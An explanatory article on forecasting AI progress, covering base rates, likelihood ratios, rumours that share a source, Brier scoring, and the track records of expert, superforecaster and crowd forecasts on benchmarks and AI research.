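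1. Write a question that a stranger could settle. "Will this optimizer catch on?" is too vague. A better one is "By 31 December 2027, will any of eight named companies state in a technical report or system card that it trained a publicly available model with this optimizer?" A company that uses the optimizer and keeps quiet about it counts as a "no".
2. Find a base rate. She looks up earlier training methods that were six months old and that none of the eight companies had yet reported using. If the companies reported using 20 of 200 such methods within the next year, the base rate is 10 percent.
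3. List the evidence with dates: when each item became public, roughly when the experiments ran, who produced it and where that person got it.
4. Estimate a likelihood ratio for each item from the same past cases.
5. Correct for lag and for items that share an origin.
6. Multiply the odds by the ratios, convert the result to a probability, and save it with the date and the reasons.
7. Score the forecast when the deadline arrives.

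Good forecasters tend to start from a base rate. For *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) spoke to some of the top 1 to 2 percent of more than 500 people on Foretell, a forecasting site that CSET ran. All of them based their initial forecasts on the question's general properties, such as its base rate.

### From 10 to 40 percent

In September a university group replicated the preprint's main result, and in November an anonymous account claimed that one of the eight companies was training a model with the optimizer. The forecaster counts how many of her 200 earlier methods had each kind of evidence at the same age. These counts and ratios are illustrative, and real ones might be quite different.

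| Evidence at six months | Methods a company later reported using (20) | Other methods (180) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another group replicated the result | 12 (60%) | 36 (20%) | 3 |
| Someone claimed a company was using it | 6 (30%) | 27 (15%) | 2 |

A base rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. The replication raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent, and the rumour raises them to 6 to 9:

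probability = 6 ÷ (6 + 9) = 40 percent

The ratio for rumours depends on only six successful methods. With four, the ratio would be 1.3 and the forecast 31 percent, while with eight, the ratio would be 2.7 and the forecast 47 percent.

Multiplying the ratios also works only if, among methods with the same outcome, replicated ones attract no more rumours than the rest. But people may gossip mainly about methods that others have already replicated. She can check this in the 48 replicated methods alone. If 5 of the 12 successes and 12 of the 36 others also had a rumour, then 5 of the 17 methods with both succeeded, and her forecast should be 29 percent instead of 40.

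The lag between training and release matters because companies usually describe a model's training only when they release it. A model that was in training in November might come out in the summer, well before the deadline. If the question closed on 31 March, even a true rumour might hardly raise the probability, and the base rate would be lower too. The account could also be repeating old news of an experiment that the company has since abandoned.

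### Five reposts of one rumour

Suppose she instead sees the rumour in five reposts, all copied from the same post. She still has one piece of evidence, so the probability is still 40 percent. If she multiplied the odds by 2 for each repost, they would become 3 × 2⁵ to 9, or 96 to 9, a probability of about 91 percent. Counting the original post too would raise this to 96 percent. The number of reposts depends mostly on how exciting the claim is and how many followers the accounts have.

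Another post warrants its own likelihood ratio only if its author knows something the first author didn't. Press coverage of Q*, for example, mostly repeated a single report. To check for repetition, a forecaster can look for the earliest version of a claim and for wording or mistakes that several posts share. Often the forecaster won't be able to tell whether the posts are independent, and treating them as one is then safer.

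Papers can also share an origin. A group that replicates a result with the original code may reproduce a bug or a badly tuned baseline along with it. A preprint, a newsletter article about it and a popular thread on the article are all evidence from one experiment.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

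The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1.

| Forecast | Score if a company reports using the optimizer | Score if none does | Average score if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (base rate alone) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 91% (reposts counted separately) | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

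If a company does report using the optimizer, the forecaster who counted every repost gets a nearly perfect score, while the careful forecaster gets 0.36. The careful method does better only over many such questions, where its average score is lower, at 0.24 against 0.50.

A few successful predictions are weak evidence of forecasting skill. If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of five coin tosses, about 31 will get all five right by chance, and those 31 would be the ones with a reputation on X. Predictions about AI are also less independent than coin tosses, because someone who always expects fast progress will be right about five benchmarks in a fast year. It takes a hundred or more of a forecaster's predictions to tell whether the events she calls 40 percent likely happen 40 percent of the time or only 30 percent.

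*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) finds that language models still forecast less accurately than a group of experts. It also describes two components of the Brier score, calibration and resolution. Calibration is whether events given a 40 percent chance happen about 40 percent of the time. Resolution is whether the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Someone who gives every new training method the 10 percent base rate may be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution.

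### How people who follow AI have done

Several groups of people who follow AI have made forecasts and checked them afterwards. Some expected too little progress and some too much.

In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI: three on language-model benchmark scores and one on a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups underestimated progress, but four questions is a small sample, and rapid improvement in language models drove all four results.

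The institute also runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The experts' forecasts were still far too low, but the gap between 14 and 33 percent is only about three problems.

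A later survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, using whatever they knew from their own work and reading. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4, which implied a doubling roughly every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours by December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

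People recruited largely through X did better on a similar task. For a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The survey showed them the best scores so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
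|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after OpenAI's o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

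The group's success at forecasting benchmarks doesn't show that X made its members better informed. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and a group with that outlook would forecast well in any year of fast progress.

*AI 2027* drew on benchmark trends, estimates of computing power and papers such as the one on Coconut, and it forecast faster progress than occurred in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, while most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion against $18 billion.

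The 65 percent comes from just 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 percent, but weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Even the result for a single measure can depend on what it is compared with. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the group's central model, but only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. The group graded its own predictions, though it published the calculations.

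The longest forecasting record belongs to an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes sifting through papers, model releases and news, and debating them with researchers and people who build AI systems. Of the review's 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for those that were partly right. Of the latest ten, two came true, five were partly right and three were wrong.

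The 16 research predictions made up to 2024 did a little better than average: nine were correct and two were partly correct. Many of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for instance, the team predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, but this happened later.

The State of AI Report's predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The team says most were unlikely events, and if so, a score of 48 percent is impressive, but the team chose the events and graded the results itself. Giving partial credit also takes judgement. The team gave it to a forecast about opposition to data centres, which did become a campaign issue, but the forecast also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

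### Tournaments that asked for arXiv counts

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions covered benchmarks, computing power, economic indicators and the number of preprints that arXiv would receive in various subfields. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the number of preprints.

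Despite the prize money, their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. A forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores 0. Prieto suspects that a six-month count of preprints depends more on conference deadlines than on a topic's growth.

Foretell asked similar questions, and two of them show how much the closing date matters. The first was about the number of AI preprints from July to September 2020. Its 64 forecasters gave the correct range a 56 percent probability, according to the archive kept by the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020). Their mean forecast was 10,793, and the true count was 10,808. But the question stayed open until the quarter ended, so late forecasters could see most of the data.

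The other question covered July to December 2021 and closed on 1 July. Its 66 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance to there being fewer than 26,000 preprints, and the actual count was below 26,000 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021). For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them and runs from 0 to 2. The 2020 forecast scores 0.27 and the 2021 forecast 1.26. Giving each of the five ranges 20 percent would have scored 0.80.

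A crude extrapolation would also have beaten the crowd in 2021. Doubling the count for July to September 2020 gives about 21,600, and the correct range allowed for growth of up to 20 percent on that. The crowd also did well on a Metaculus (2019) question, where 42 forecasters had a median of 27,400 AI papers for 2019 and the answer was 27,050. But the question was open from August to the end of October, and most of that year's papers were already online by the time it closed.

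### Does reading the literature help?

None of these track records directly tests whether access to papers or social media improves AI forecasts, because the groups chose their own reading, answered different questions and faced different deadlines. In the 2022 tournament, the experts, who presumably knew the literature better, were closer than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, but this is only a hint that knowing the literature helps. Across all fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate on questions within the experts' own domains.

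Wen and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison when they tested GPT-4.1, which did better when given whole papers but not when given abstracts. Their result is weak evidence about people or about forecasts of capability. A direct test would give several hundred forecasters the same dated questions and benchmark histories, then let a randomly chosen half also read new papers and posts.

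### CSET's cluster lists and expert review

Another use for the literature is to show experts research they don't already follow. Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, tried this at CSET for the US Department of Defense:

1. They collected papers by authors at institutions affiliated with the department.
2. They found the research clusters containing those papers, which were 34,387 of the 85,643 on CSET's map.
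3. They measured each cluster's recent growth and how often papers in other clusters cited it.
4. They kept clusters in which a defence paper was central or highly cited and had citations from elsewhere, at least half the papers were about AI, and citations from other clusters were in the top fifth. This left 17.
5. They sent the list to six people who knew the department's use of AI, and held a discussion a week later.

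The participants were largely unfamiliar with one fast-growing cluster on detecting forged images, and thought it might matter for national security. They also noticed that eight of the clusters together pointed to progress in robots and navigation. They learned nothing from a cluster on deep neural networks because it was too broad. Participants with the largest professional networks benefited least from the exercise.

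The list contained no cluster on large language models, two years after ChatGPT's release. Probasco and Schoeberl attribute this to the delay between discoveries and papers. The participants noticed the gap immediately, which is a good reason to involve people. But the workshop produced topics for discussion, not forecasts, and Probasco and Schoeberl say their method won't reliably predict applications.

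It could still supply the first step of a forecast. A forecaster might turn the forgery cluster into a question about whether a detector will exceed a stated accuracy on a named test by a given date. Each expert should then write down a probability before the discussion, so that one confident speaker doesn't determine all six probabilities.

### When to depart from the trend

A forecaster can often do well by ignoring the news and extending the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a simple rule that predicted no change nor one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suited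 these rules.

Foretell's crowd forecast more accurately than projections from historical data on 16 measures, ranging from trade to AI publications. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* divides each error by the width of the projection's 95 percent interval. For US trade with China in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd predicted $510 billion and the true figure was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the projection's scaled error was 0.5 and the crowd's was 0.3.

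Across all 16 measures, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. The crowd was clearly better on eight measures, worse on three and level on five. Another edition, CSET's *Crowd performance analysis*, puts the errors at 0.28 and 0.54. In that edition, the crowd predicted the number of AI publications almost exactly, while the projection was too high. The projection did better on computer vision's share of papers. Some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were forecasting, and 16 measures is a small sample.

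The crowd's largest advantage was on the share of software jobs that allowed remote work, probably because everyone in 2020 knew about the pandemic, which the historical data did not include. Knowing about an event that is missing from the data is the best kind of reason to depart from a trend.

A promising preprint usually isn't a reason to depart from the trend. Benchmark scores rose in the past because researchers kept finding new methods, so extending the trend already assumes that they will find more. A paper justifies a departure if it reports something the trend could not reflect, such as a direct measurement on the same test under conditions that the next model is likely to share. The harness results on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026 justified one because the official scores were still close to zero. So did OpenAI's announcement of o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24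 percent.

Clever arguments can mislead forecasters. Many people in the AI Digest survey thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at security competitions invites scrutiny. Partly for that reason, and partly because they did not extend the existing trend, their median forecast was 20 points too low. A test's ceiling is a sounder reason to expect slower gains, but the forecasters who predicted 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified had considered the ceiling and still guessed too high.

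A rumour justifies departing from the trend when it gives a checkable detail, comes from someone with independent knowledge, and concerns a model that could be public before the deadline. Even then, the forecaster should move only part of the way towards what the rumour implies. Suppose the trend gives a 10 percent chance that a benchmark score will pass 75 percent by June, and there is a rumour that an unreleased model already scores 80 percent. The forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the rumour is accurate and the model will be out in time. If both turn out to be true, she puts the chance of passing 75 percent at 90 percent. Otherwise, she keeps the trend's 10 percent. Her forecast is then 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10, or 30 percent.
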